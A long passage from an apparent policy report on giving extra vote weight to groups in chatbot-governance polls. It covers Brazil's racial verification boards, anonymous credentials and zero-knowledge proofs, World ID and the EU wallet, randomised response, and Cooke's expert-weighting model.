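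Replacing names with account numbers does not remove the legal problem. A legal specialist pointed out that newer rules also cover data under a pseudonym. Some American lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses instead of asking. Interviewees in other industries often saw such estimates as an invasion of privacy, especially for sensitive attributes. Some were more comfortable with estimates for a whole group, such as the percentage of women in a dataset. A developer could use group estimates to check whether an implausible number of people claim a status, but not to decide whose claim is false.

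The interviews date from 2020 or earlier, and Andrus and colleagues recruited people partly through their own contacts, so the interviews don't show how common each problem is. But the companies only asked people to state their demographics, and a developer who also demands proof should expect more people to refuse.

### Why Brazilian universities judge appearance

Brazilian universities have gone much further and check race. In *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions*, Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues (2023) report that all federal universities have had to reserve places by income and race since 2012, and find that the racial quotas have raised the share of Black students. Because the places are valuable, applicants who don't qualify also have a reason to claim them.

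The University of São Paulo introduced racial quotas for its 2018 admissions. For the first five years, applicants only had to declare that they were *preto* (black), *pardo* (brown or mixed) or indigenous. Black student groups reported many cases of fraud, the press covered them, and the university began checking claims by Black and brown applicants in 2023. Módolo (2026), in *Heteroidentificação na Universidade de São Paulo*, describes the first three years of these checks. He helped to design the system and train the people who run it, so he is well informed but not a neutral observer.

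Other universities had set up similar boards as early as the 2000s. *Seeing race like a state*, a study of federal institutions, reports that these universities acted after Black movements and student collectives demanded controls on fraud. The pressure for checks so came largely from the group the quotas were meant to help.

The boards look only at skin colour, facial features and hair. An applicant with Black grandparents fails if the board does not see the applicant as Black. The reasoning is that racial discrimination in Brazil depends mainly on appearance, so the places should go to people whom others treat as Black. Most Brazilian universities use the same criterion, according to Módolo, who cites a survey of 69 federal institutions in Santos (2021), *Mapa das comissões de heteroidentificação étnico-racial das universidades federais brasileiras*. The criterion gives a board something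 to observe, but it does not check how the applicant identifies.

At São Paulo, two boards of five people judge each applicant's photograph, each deciding by majority vote. Applicants they don't approve go to an "interview" with no real questions, where five people look at the applicant, in 2025 always by video, and vote again. Those who fail can appeal to a separate board. Those who lose the appeal can still compete for an unreserved place, but only if their exam results are good enough.

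### How many claims the boards reject

The boards considered 5,568 applications from 2023 to 2025. The table gives Módolo's figures as percentages. Fuvest is the university's own entrance exam, ENEM is the national exam, and Provão Paulista is an exam for pupils at state schools.

| Exam and year | Approved from photograph | Approved at interview | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuvest 2023 | 63 | 65 | 36 |
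| Fuvest 2024 | 75 | 39 | 28 |
| Fuvest 2025 | 91 | 49 | 49 |
| ENEM 2023 | 60 | 87 | 4 |
| ENEM 2024 | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| ENEM 2025 | 89 | 56 | 100 |
| Provão Paulista 2024 | 73 | 51 | 20 |
| Provão Paulista 2025 | 92 | 70 | 40 |

These percentages imply that the boards rejected roughly 9 percent of all applications before appeals (9 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025). The estimate is crude because the figures are not fully consistent. For ENEM in 2023, they imply about 35 rejections, but Módolo counts 49 appeals.

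The rejection rate doesn't measure how often people lie, because some rejected applicants may sincerely consider themselves Black or brown, and the expectation of a check probably kept some impostors from applying. Approvals based on photographs rose from 61 percent of applications in 2023 to 91 percent in 2025, which could mean that fewer impostors applied or that the boards became more lenient.

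Appeals show how often boards disagree about people near the boundary. The highest success rate (11 of 11 appeals) and the lowest (2 of 49) both come from small numbers, but the Fuvest rates are still high, between 28 and 49 percent. Módolo suggests several explanations, including different standards on the two boards and pressure on the university to be more careful.

A developer can test checkers of doctors' letters by giving them forgeries, because it knows which letters are fake. Judgments of appearance can't be tested this way. The university could show the same applicants to two boards that don't know each other's decisions, but this would measure how often the boards agree, not how often they are right.

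### What the courts have said

Brazil's Supreme Court upheld racial quotas in universities in 2012. In 2017 it upheld a 20 percent racial quota in public-sector recruitment and ruled that officials may check the race candidates declare, if the checks respect human dignity and candidates can contest the decision and defend themselves.

Federal prosecutors and public defenders concluded that a recent national exam for government jobs had not met these standards (Ministério Público Federal and Defensoria Pública da União, *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025*, 2025). They objected that rejected candidates were told only that they did not fit the category, and could not see the board's report or their photographs, or attach documents to an appeal. The organisers published the board members' names the night before the assessments, which left almost no time to look for conflicts of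 interest. Some rejected candidates had passed checks by other boards.

The ministry in charge replied that its rules did not require detailed reasons, that brief answers spared candidates embarrassment, and that each board decided independently. It also denied complaints that boards had systematically excluded lighter-skinned Black candidates. The prosecutors asked it to delay the results and reopen appeals, but it refused.

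At the University of São Paulo, applicants filed 103 lawsuits over the boards in three years, including 79 in 2024. Módolo examined 79 of the 103, leaving out those that were sealed or about something else. Applicants won 20 percent of the 2023 cases, 55 percent of the 2024 cases and none of the five from 2025. These results are from the lowest court, and some are only preliminary orders.

The 2024 figure followed wide press coverage of two applicants, one for law and one for medicine, whom boards had rejected by video. The head of the university promised to hold all assessments in person from 2025, but the university moved them all online instead.

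### The case for and against the boards

The main argument for the boards is that self-declaration alone let impostors take reserved places from genuine applicants. The boards also use a criterion that matches the policy's purpose, and many Black organisations support them.

Critics object to officials judging race at all. Campos, an expert quoted in The Brazilian Report, warns that a list of physical features such as nose size makes race look like an objective classification. *Seeing race like a state* points out that racial boundaries in Brazil are blurred, and a yes-or-no decision is hardest to make about people in the middle. Costa and Lima, in *Sobre quem somos e sobre o que dizem que somos*, observed interviews at a university in Rio de Janeiro and found a tension between the objective procedure and the subjective judgments people made within it. Standard forms and training may make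 boards more consistent, but their members still have to judge who counts as brown.

A study of one federal university, *Comissões de heteroidentificação racial para acesso em universidades federais*, found that the university's racial verification board significantly reduced the number of self-declared Black people who got in. It concludes that such boards call into question what it means to be Black in Brazil. The number would fall whether the board rejected impostors or genuine members, so the drop alone doesn't show which happened.

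For an AI developer, the Brazilian boards show that checking demographics can be burdensome as well as inaccurate. Applicants put up with photographs, interviews and appeals because they want a university place, but few people would do so for four more units of weight in a poll about a chatbot.

### When checks leave a group with less weight

Demographic checks can keep out genuine members at several points. Some have no proof, such as people with an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Others have proof but fear that their employer or family will find out they belong to the group. Others submit proof and are wrongly rejected. The total loss can be large even if the loss at each point may look acceptable by itself.

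Suppose 10 percent of the 200 patients in the medication poll have no doctor's letter. Of the remaining 180, 20 percent refuse to send theirs, which leaves 144. The checkers wrongly reject 10 percent of these, so about 130 patients get the fivefold weight. The checks stop 90 percent of the 490 impostors, so 49 impostors get it too. Everyone else keeps an ordinary vote.

The check lowers the patients' share of the total weight from 7.8 to 6.7 percent, even though the share of people with extra weight who are really patients rises from 29 to 73 percent. With a multiplier, impostors take most of their weight from the healthy majority, so removing them gives the patients little, while each patient who fails the check loses four units of weight.

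With $m$ as the multiplier and $p$ as the group's fraction of all participants, let $g$ be the fraction of genuine members who pass and $v$ the fraction of all participants who have extra weight after the checks. The group's share is then

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(1+(m-1)g\bigr)}{1+(m-1)v}.$$

If every claimant gets the extra weight, this formula reduces to the earlier one for a poll without checks. In this poll, checks reduce the patients' share if fewer than 81 percent of patients pass. Even a check that stopped every impostor would reduce that share if fewer than 79 percent of patients passed.

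The table shows the patients' share of the total weight when the checks stop 90 percent of the impostors. The middle column assumes that patients who don't pass the checks leave the poll altogether, perhaps because the request for proof offends or frightens them.

| Patients who pass | Fivefold weight, others keep ordinary vote | Fivefold weight, other patients leave | 20 percent share, others keep ordinary vote |
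|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 percent | 9.1 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| 80 percent | 7.8 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| 60 percent | 6.4 | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| 40 percent | 4.9 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| 20 percent | 3.5 | 2.0 | 10.3 |

If only 20 percent of patients pass the check and the rest leave, patients have slightly less than the 2 percent of the vote they would get from equal votes with no checks.

Checks are far more useful when the developer reserves a fixed share of the weight for patients. Impostors then take their weight mainly from real patients, so removing the impostors helps even if many patients fail the check. Checking increases real patients' share of the total weight as long as at least 14 of the 200 pass. But each of those 14 would count about 39 times as much as an ordinary participant, and they might not be typical patients. Patients who fear exposure may also worry more about what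 a chatbot does with medical information, and the reserved share would no longer reflect their views.

Checks are more worthwhile when more people lie. The highest estimate of lying from the flu vaccination experiment was 22.8 percent. If that percentage of healthy people lied, checks would increase the patients' share under the fivefold weight as long as at least 46 percent of patients passed them.

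The developer also has to consider how impostors vote. The table below shows the percentage of the weighted vote in favour of detailed advice in the earlier case where 130 patients and 49 impostors pass, assuming that patients who pass have the same opinions as those who don't.

| How the 490 impostors vote | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Like other healthy people | 43.1 | 42.7 |
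| All yes | 52.4 | 43.8 |
| All no | 37.0 | 42.0 |

Without impostors or checks, the result would be 43.7 percent. The checks move the result slightly further from that figure if impostors have ordinary opinions, but much closer to it if impostors all vote the same way. In the second case, they also stop a yes campaign from winning. A developer may therefore accept a smaller share for patients to protect against an organised campaign.

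Before the poll, the developer could try the check on patients recruited through a clinic to see whether enough would pass. If 30 of 50 completed it, the estimated pass rate would be 60 percent, plus or minus 14 points. That is well below the 81 percent needed under the fivefold weight, so patients would do better without the check unless the developer expects a campaign. The pass rate in the poll would probably be even lower, because patients at a clinic already have a doctor.

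## Checking a status without learning who someone is

A patient who won't send the developer a doctor's letter may still be willing to say that they are ill, and may object only to sharing the name, address and medical details in the letter. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have designed credentials that let people prove one fact about themselves and keep the rest private. Each credential is a digital statement signed by an issuer, such as a clinic or a government office. Only the issuer can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.

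### Showing one line of a document

Suppose a clinic looks up a patient's records once and issues a credential with four attributes: name, date of birth, region and illness. In the medication poll, the patient wants to show only the last one. This is called selective disclosure. One common method has four steps:

1. The clinic attaches a long random number to each attribute and turns each pair into a short code, or hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the attribute.
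2. The clinic signs the list of four hashes and gives the patient the list, the signature and the random numbers.
3. The patient sends the developer the signed list, the name of the illness and the random number for that attribute.
4. The developer recalculates the hash, finds it on the list and checks the clinic's signature.

The developer sees the other three attributes only as hashes. Without the random numbers, the developer could hash every name in a phone book and look for a match.

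With this method, the patient shows the same signed list every time, so if they also show it to a pharmacy that knows their name, the pharmacy and the developer can compare records and work out how that person voted. The clinic could recognise the list too. A batch of single-use credentials, each with fresh random numbers, stops the pharmacy from making the match, but the clinic could still make it.

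### Proving possession of a secret key

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by letting someone prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system that uses such proofs. When someone enrols, they get a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The holder can later prove that they know the secret key for some public key on the list, without showing which.

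An example with tiny numbers shows how someone can prove that they know a secret key without revealing it. All results are remainders after division by 23. The patient's secret key is 7, and the public key is $2^7 = 128$, which leaves 13. To prove that they know the 7, the patient's phone picks a random number, 5, and sends the developer $2^5 = 32$, which leaves 9. The developer replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone calculates $5 + 3\times 7 = 26$ and sends 4, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The developer then checks that

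$$2^4 = 9\times 13^3,$$

and both sides leave 16. The check works because $2^{r+cx}=2^r\,(2^x)^c$ for any secret key $x$, random number $r$ and challenge $c$.

A person who doesn't know the secret key can prepare an answer in advance only by guessing the challenge, which works one time in 11 here. The developer learns nothing about the key, because the random number hides it. The developer could have invented the same exchange alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating the opening number to fit.

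With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers too large for that. They also use a longer proof that covers the whole list, so the developer learns that the voter holds one of the clinic's keys but not which one.

### One code per vote

If a proof reveals nothing about its holder, one patient could use it to vote a hundred times. Adler and colleagues describe a remedy similar to an older method for stopping people from spending a digital coin twice. The holder's phone combines the secret key with the service's name to produce a code called a nullifier. The developer stores these codes and rejects any ballot whose code is already stored.

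In the example, suppose the name of the medication poll translates into the number 3. The patient's code is then $3^7$, which leaves a remainder of 2, and it stays 2 however often they try to vote. If another poll's name translates into 4, the same patient's code there is $4^7$, which leaves 8. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the code comes from the secret key behind the credential, so the patient can't make one up. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell that the two codes belong to the same person, and the issuer can't match either code to a public key on its list.

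If the developer uses the same name for all twelve monthly polls, each participant has the same code all year, and the developer can connect their twelve ballots. Giving each poll its own name prevents this, but then the developer can't punish someone for lying by excluding them from the next 11 polls. That penalty reduced the share of claims to check from 80 to 25 percent.

### Personhood and status

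Adler and colleagues set two requirements for personhood credentials, which show that their holder is a real person. The issuer must give each person at most one credential and limit the effects of theft or transfer, for example by making credentials expire. The credential must also not let anyone trace its holder's activity from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

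To enforce the limit, an issuer can rely on identity documents, biometric measurements such as iris scans, or people vouching for one another. Vouching is weakest at showing that someone has not enrolled before, because a person can have separate groups of friends vouch for them under different names. An issuer that relies on identity documents can keep a list of used passport numbers without recording which credential it issued for each one.

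Adler and colleagues name public consultation on AI systems as one possible use of personhood credentials. A personhood credential stops people from using extra accounts, but it doesn't show whether its holder is ill. Adler and colleagues mention that people could combine it with a status credential, which stops false claims.

For each check, the table shows what yes voters in the medication poll would need to do to overcome the no side's lead of 1,360 units. It assumes that the checks work perfectly.

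| The developer checks | Healthy person acting alone | Patient acting alone | Healthy people with one account each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 272 extra accounts | 273 extra accounts | 341 false ticks |
| Personhood only | impossible | impossible | 341 false ticks |
| Status only | 1,361 extra accounts | 273 extra accounts | impossible |
| Both | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The developer also has to tie the two credentials together. Otherwise, a patient could vote with their status credential and lend it to healthy friends, who would use it with their own personhood credentials. One solution is to require a one-time code from the status credential too, so that each status credential can raise the weight of only one ballot. Another is to issue both credentials for the same secret key.

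Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person online. One person can therefore have several personhood credentials. If the developer accepts credentials from three issuers, each person can vote three times, and 681 healthy yes voters could win the poll by each casting two extra votes. If the developer accepts credentials from only one issuer, it excludes everyone who cannot or will not enrol with that issuer.

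### The European wallet

The European Union is building a system that people could eventually use to prove many kinds of status. Every member state must offer a Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for storing and sharing official documents. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), using the wallet is voluntary and generally free.

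Antena 3's *Actele tale, într-o singură aplicație* reports that the wallet will support selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs, and that issuers are not allowed to track how people use their documents. It says the wallet can hold documents such as identity cards, university diplomas and medical prescriptions. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds disability certificates and says that information from state registers will confirm what people are entitled to. Each of these documents could support a status claim, though none is a perfect match for the status being claimed.

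| Document | What a participant could prove | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card | Being over or under some age | People without official papers |
| Disability certificate | Having an officially recognised disability | Disabled people whom no authority has assessed |
| University diploma | Having a degree in pharmacy | Whether the person still has a licence |
| Prescription | Having been prescribed a certain drug | Untreated patients, and which illness the drug was for |

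The wallet was due by 24 December 2026. On 2 December, Daily Baltic reported that a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline. In September, Italy, France and Finland were furthest ahead, while Sweden did not plan a release before 2028, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. By November, the European Commission had not listed any national wallet as certified, and one industry expert thought the formal certification requirements might not be complete until late 2027 (Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*).

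Early versions of the wallet may not help the medication poll much. *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, a page by VARAM, the Latvian ministry in charge, says Latvia's first version will let people identify themselves and sign documents, but people in the poll need to prove an attribute without identifying themselves. A company that isn't registered in an EU country also can't sign up to request information from wallets, even if it has customers in the EU, so an American AI developer would need a European subsidiary or partner.

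Privacy groups doubt that the wallet will be as untraceable as promised. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that two of them, EDRi and epicenter.works, told the EU in March 2026 that its draft rules would weaken the protection against tracing and make facial biometrics mandatory.

### World ID

World ID, which began in 2023 as Worldcoin, is a large working system for proving personhood. To enroll, people look into a metal ball called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises, and the system checks that they have not enrolled before. They can then prove to an app or website that they are a unique person. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a comparison of such designs, says World ID uses a zero-knowledge proof with a separate one-time code for each context. By the company's count, about 18 million people have enrolled, or roughly one in 450 worldwide.

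*Clear Human Web* lists personhood credentials separately, as a framework that nobody has deployed. Adler and colleagues leave open whether World ID and similar systems meet their two requirements.

Regulators have objected mainly to how the company enrols people. In early 2024, Spaniards queued in shopping centres for iris scans that could earn them about €80 in cryptocurrency. The Spanish data protection agency ordered a halt in March, after about 400,000 people had taken part. It had received complaints that the company gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. In December, the Bavarian data protection authority, which was responsible because the company's European base was in Bavaria, ordered the company to delete all the iris records collected in Europe. El País' *Vuelven a España las cámaras que fotografían el iris* (2026) reports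 that World returned to Spain in February 2026 with new technology and without paying people for scans.

Kenya's regulator also made the company delete its data. It ruled that giving people cryptocurrency for enrolling violated the requirement that they share their data voluntarily, and that the company should have assessed the privacy risks first (Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*).

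Colombia's order to shut down the company's data processing became final on 18 June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. The company had argued that its iris codes were no longer personal data because it encrypted them, split them and stored the pieces separately. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* explains that the authority rejected this argument because the system could still identify people. So a system can hide people's identity when they use a credential and still break privacy law when it enrols them.

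World ID could limit each person to one vote in the medication poll, but it could not show who is ill. The company registers only adults, so the credential also implies that its holder is at least 18.

### Proof of age

The market for digital proof is most developed for age, because laws restrict what children can buy and see. In September 2026, British pubs and clubs became able to accept digital ID as proof of age, and the EU has an age verification app separate from its digital identity wallet (Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases*). If such systems can prove that someone is under 25 as well as over 18, a developer could use them to give young adults' votes more weight.

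Some other age systems guess people's age from a photograph or from how they behave online, instead of checking a document. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that systems based on online behaviour were failing. California's law on age checks by operating systems relies on the age users declare, which is a status claim like the tick in the medication poll. A developer who accepts an "age signal" from another company therefore has to find out whether anyone checked the age.

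### Renting a credential

Cryptography can prove that a vote comes from a valid credential, but not that the holder decided how to vote. A campaign could pay real patients and other participants to vote its way, much as some people in colonial Punjab got land through a real member of an agricultural caste.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify many accounts. People would use their credentials to verify accounts, then hand the accounts over to AI systems, much as companies already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The existing market for fraudulent accounts is worth between \$4.8 million and \$128 million a year, by one estimate from 2022. These examples don't show how many people would rent out a vote.

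A limit of one vote per credential makes renting credentials more expensive, because a campaign must pay a different person for each vote. If the medication poll checks both personhood and status, a campaign could still win by getting 681 healthy participants to switch from no to yes, since each switch reduces the no side's lead by two. If each accepted \$5, the campaign would pay \$3,405, about 25 times the cost of the fake accounts that could win the unchecked poll. Someone with strong views or a commercial interest could easily afford that.

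A face check at the time of voting would stop people from handing their phone to someone else to vote with. World ID has one that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026), still a draft in October 2026, describes another that moves biometric data off the phone. A sealed-off part of a cloud server processes the raw images and confirms the match. Neither check helps if the real holder looks into the camera and then votes as instructed.

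The developer should also avoid giving people a receipt that proves how they voted. If it publishes every ballot next to its one-time code so that participants can check that their vote was counted, a patient could sell their vote by showing the buyer which code is theirs.

### Issuers that make mistakes or cheat

The developer has to trust the issuer. If a health register wrongly lists one healthy person in 200, a clinic that relies on it will certify 49 of the 9,800 healthy participants, even though none of them lied. A dishonest clinic could sell status credentials to healthy people or issue them for people who don't exist. Personhood credentials from an honest second issuer would stop the clinic from inventing voters, but not from selling false diagnoses to real people.

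Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer may know of weaknesses in its own system that let it issue fraudulent credentials, and that a trustworthy issuer may become less so over time. They suggest outside audits. An auditor can find signs of a problem just by counting the keys on the clinic's list. If it has 1,000 keys for an illness that only 600 people in its area should have, the auditor has reason to ask the clinic about the difference.

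Privacy makes fraud harder to undo. If an auditor discovers after the vote that 100 of the clinic's credentials were false, the clinic can withdraw them. But the developer cannot tell which ballots were cast with them, because the proofs hide which credential each voter used. The developer would have to repeat the poll or recount it without any extra weight.

### People whom no issuer will certify

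Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a personhood credential. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. When people lose their phones, an issuer that replaces credentials too readily lets some people collect several, but if it is too strict, honest people lose their vote.

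For checking status, credentials could still be a large improvement on doctors' letters. In the earlier example, only about 130 of the 200 patients got extra weight by sending letters, and patients had 6.7 percent of the total. If the 20 patients without a letter can't get a credential, but all the others use one and no check fails, 180 patients get the extra weight. With no impostors, the patients' share rises to 8.6 percent.

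But if another 60 patients cannot prove their status, even anonymously, because they have no suitable phone or live where no clinic issues credentials, only 120 get the extra weight, and the share falls to 6.5 percent.

### What the results give away

Even with perfect proofs, the published results can reveal information about voters. Suppose the developer announces that 4,080 people voted yes, with a total weight of 4,720. Each patient adds four extra units, so the difference of 640 means that 160 patients voted yes. Revealing that number is harmless in a group of 200.

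In a small region, publishing both the number of voters and their total weight can reveal how a patient voted. Suppose a patient's vote has a weight of 5 and everyone else's has a weight of 1. If 30 people took part and their total weight is 34, exactly one of them is a patient. If 12 people voted yes and their total weight is 16, the patient was among them. Anyone in the region who knows who has the illness can then tell how that person voted. Publishing only the weighted percentage, 47.1, would still reveal that the region has at least one patient, because 30 equal votes cannot produce that figure.

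A live total is even riskier. If it goes up by five just after a colleague votes, anyone watching learns that the colleague is ill and how they voted.

Combining proofs can also expose people. If 200 patients are spread evenly over 50 regions, each region has four patients. A participant who proves both their region and their sex belongs to a group of about two, and one who also proves their age range may be the only match.

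Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* summarises draft guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in July 2026. The guidelines set three tests for anonymous data: nobody can single out an individual, link records about the same individual, or infer meaningful information about one. The results from the small region would probably fail the third test. The developer can reduce the risk by publishing results only after the poll has closed, merging small regions, and asking for no more attributes than the weights require.

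### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised response is a much older way to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each person uses chance to decide whether to give a true or false answer, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it.

In the medication poll, each participant could toss two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads reports the wrong label, and everyone else reports the right one. On average, 150 of the 200 patients say they are ill, and so do 2,450 of the 9,800 healthy participants. If the list leaks, someone labelled as ill has only a 5.8 percent chance of being ill, compared with 2 percent for a random participant, and a patient can always say that the label came from the coin tosses.

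The developer can still give patients five times the weight on average. Let $a$ be the weight of a ballot labelled "ill" and $b$ the weight of one labelled "healthy". The weights must satisfy

$$0.75a+0.25b=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25a+0.75b=1,$$

which gives $a=7$ and $b=-1$. A negative weight looks strange, but it corrects for all the healthy people whom the coins have labelled as ill. If everyone follows the instructions, the no side leads by 1,360 units on average, as before, with a margin of error of about 680.

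A healthy person who skips the coins and reports being ill gets a weight of seven instead of an average of one. The lie gains six units, compared with four in the ordinary poll. On average, 227 yes voters lying this way would be enough to overturn the result, down from 341. Real patients can also gain by skipping the coins, since they get seven units instead of an average of five.

The developer could have its software toss the coins. A healthy person would then tell the software that they are ill and get an average weight of five, so lying would gain them the same four units as it would without noise.

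Checking claims no longer works either. A healthy person labelled as ill may be one of the 2,450 who got that label from the coin toss, so the developer has no grounds to punish anyone. To find the liars, it would have to learn each person's true status, which the noise was meant to hide. A participant's phone could use a credential to prove that status to the coin-tossing software, but the developer would then also need proof that nobody had tampered with the toss.

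## Setting weights by tests and records instead of claims

Doctors' letters and credentials both start from a participant's claim to be ill. A developer can avoid asking for such claims by basing weights on how well people answer test questions, how they have behaved in the past, or how they vote. People then can't gain by ticking a box falsely, but they can still cheat on a test, build up a false record or vote in a misleading pattern.

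### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight people by a test is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed around 1990. An analyst asks experts a set of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes these as questions whose answers the analyst has and the experts do not. In the medication poll, a seed question might be how many of 1,000 people who take a certain drug get a certain side effect.

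Experts answer with probabilities. In a common version, each expert gives three figures that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. The figures divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities $p_k$ of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Two scores then measure how good the answers are.

The calibration score measures whether the probabilities were right. Let $s_k$ be the share of the $N$ true answers that fell into interval $k$. The mismatch is

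$$2N\sum_k s_k\log\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

and the calibration score is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck.

The information score measures how precise the answers are. If interval $k$ covers a fraction $r_k$ of the plausible range, the score for one question is

$$\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the analyst averages it over all the questions. The plausible range covers every expert's figures and the true answer, plus a margin of 10 percent on each side.

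*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) gives each person's weight as the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer ten questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three figures for every question, with 150 in the middle, and half the true answers are above 150 and half below.

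| Expert | 90 percent range | True answers inside it | Calibration | Information | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 130–170 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 73 |
| Ben | 140–160 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 25 |
| Cara | 100–200 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 2 |

Cara is as well calibrated as Ann, but her ranges are so wide that they give almost no information. Ben is precise but overconfident. With a cut-off of 0.2, Ben would get no weight and Ann would get 97 percent of the weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

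The weights also depend on how much evidence the questions provide. If Ann's ten questions overlapped so much that they provided only as much evidence as five separate questions, her share would fall to 52 percent and Ben's would rise to 46 percent.

Cooke and a colleague compared his weights with equal weights and with the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights did best in 27 of 45 cases and beat equal weights in 44. But the comparison scored each method by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that sets Cooke's weights, so it may have favoured his method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites other evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

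### Reputation and accuracy

Tests are useful because people often don't know who the best experts are. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about one another, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. Even an honest claim to be a leading expert may therefore be a weak reason for extra weight.

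*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. Status may separate experts from beginners better than it separates experts from one another. If so, a professional licence could be a reasonable way to decide who is a pharmacist, but seniority would be a poor way to decide which pharmacist's vote should have the most weight.

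### Cheating on the test

Seed questions work only if participants can't look up the answers. In an online poll, a healthy participant with no medical training can give the questions to a chatbot and submit its estimates and ranges. This does harm if they use the chatbot to earn a high weight and then vote for what they already wanted. If they also rely on the chatbot for the real question, it does no harm, because the score then measures the accuracy of the judgment they contribute.

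The developer could supervise the test, which is expensive, or ask about facts that nobody knows yet, such as how many patients a hospital will admit next month. People could still use chatbots to make forecasts, but the chatbots couldn't find the answer online. The developer would have to wait a month before setting the weights.

A test also doesn't stop a sybil attack. Someone who knows the answers, or has a chatbot that can answer, can pass on 273 accounts as easily as on one. Identical answers would be suspicious, but an AI agent can vary them. A test also measures knowledge but not motives, so a real pharmacist can pass honestly and then vote against detailed advice because pharmacies might lose customers over it.

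For many questions, there is nothing to test. For example, whether a chatbot should give detailed medication advice depends partly on how people value convenience and safety. Using a drug quiz to set the weights for that question would give pharmacists more say over values because they know more facts.

### Weight earned over time

A developer can base weights on how people have behaved over months or years instead of on a single test. Suppose participants earn a fivefold weight by contributing useful explanations for six months, and 200 people do so honestly, with the same opinions as the patients in the original poll. A yes voter would again need 273 accounts, but would have to keep all of them active for six months. At \$3 per account per month, a recent estimate for accounts that need a verified phone number, this would cost about \$4,900, compared with less than \$140 for the accounts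 in the unchecked poll.

The delay deters people who act on impulse. But a company with a commercial interest could wait, and AI agents could write the explanations. An attacker in a hurry could buy accounts that already have good records, since the record stays with the account when the owner changes. The delay would also leave a person diagnosed last month with an ordinary vote for half a year, however much the decision mattered to them.

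A developer can search the records for signs of manipulation, but a careful attacker can hide them. On public leaderboards for AI models, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests looking for voters whose votes always improve the same model's rank. It warns that manipulation is still hard to detect when attackers spread it over many users or when a user manipulates only some votes.

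Records are even less reliable when the developer judges people by whether they agree with the crowd. In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes. The system discards the ratings of anyone who matches the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters, some of whom marked down every note they thought helpful. The filter removed most of these bad raters while they were a small minority. Once they made up about 12 percent of raters, they shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable, and the filter stopped working. Cooke's seed questions don't have this weakness, because the correct answers don't depend on what participants say.

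### Vouching and capped influence

Newcomers can gain weight faster if people with good records vouch for them. To stop attackers from vouching for unlimited accounts of their own, the developer can limit how much weight people can pass on. Suppose an account with a weight of one can give others at most half a unit in total, the accounts it vouches for can pass on at most half of what they received, and so on. If an honest participant mistakenly vouches for an attacker, all the accounts behind that one mistake have a total weight of at most

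$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1,$$

however many there are. The attacker needs more mistaken or paid vouches to get more. But a patient who knows nobody in the poll gets nothing from this scheme.

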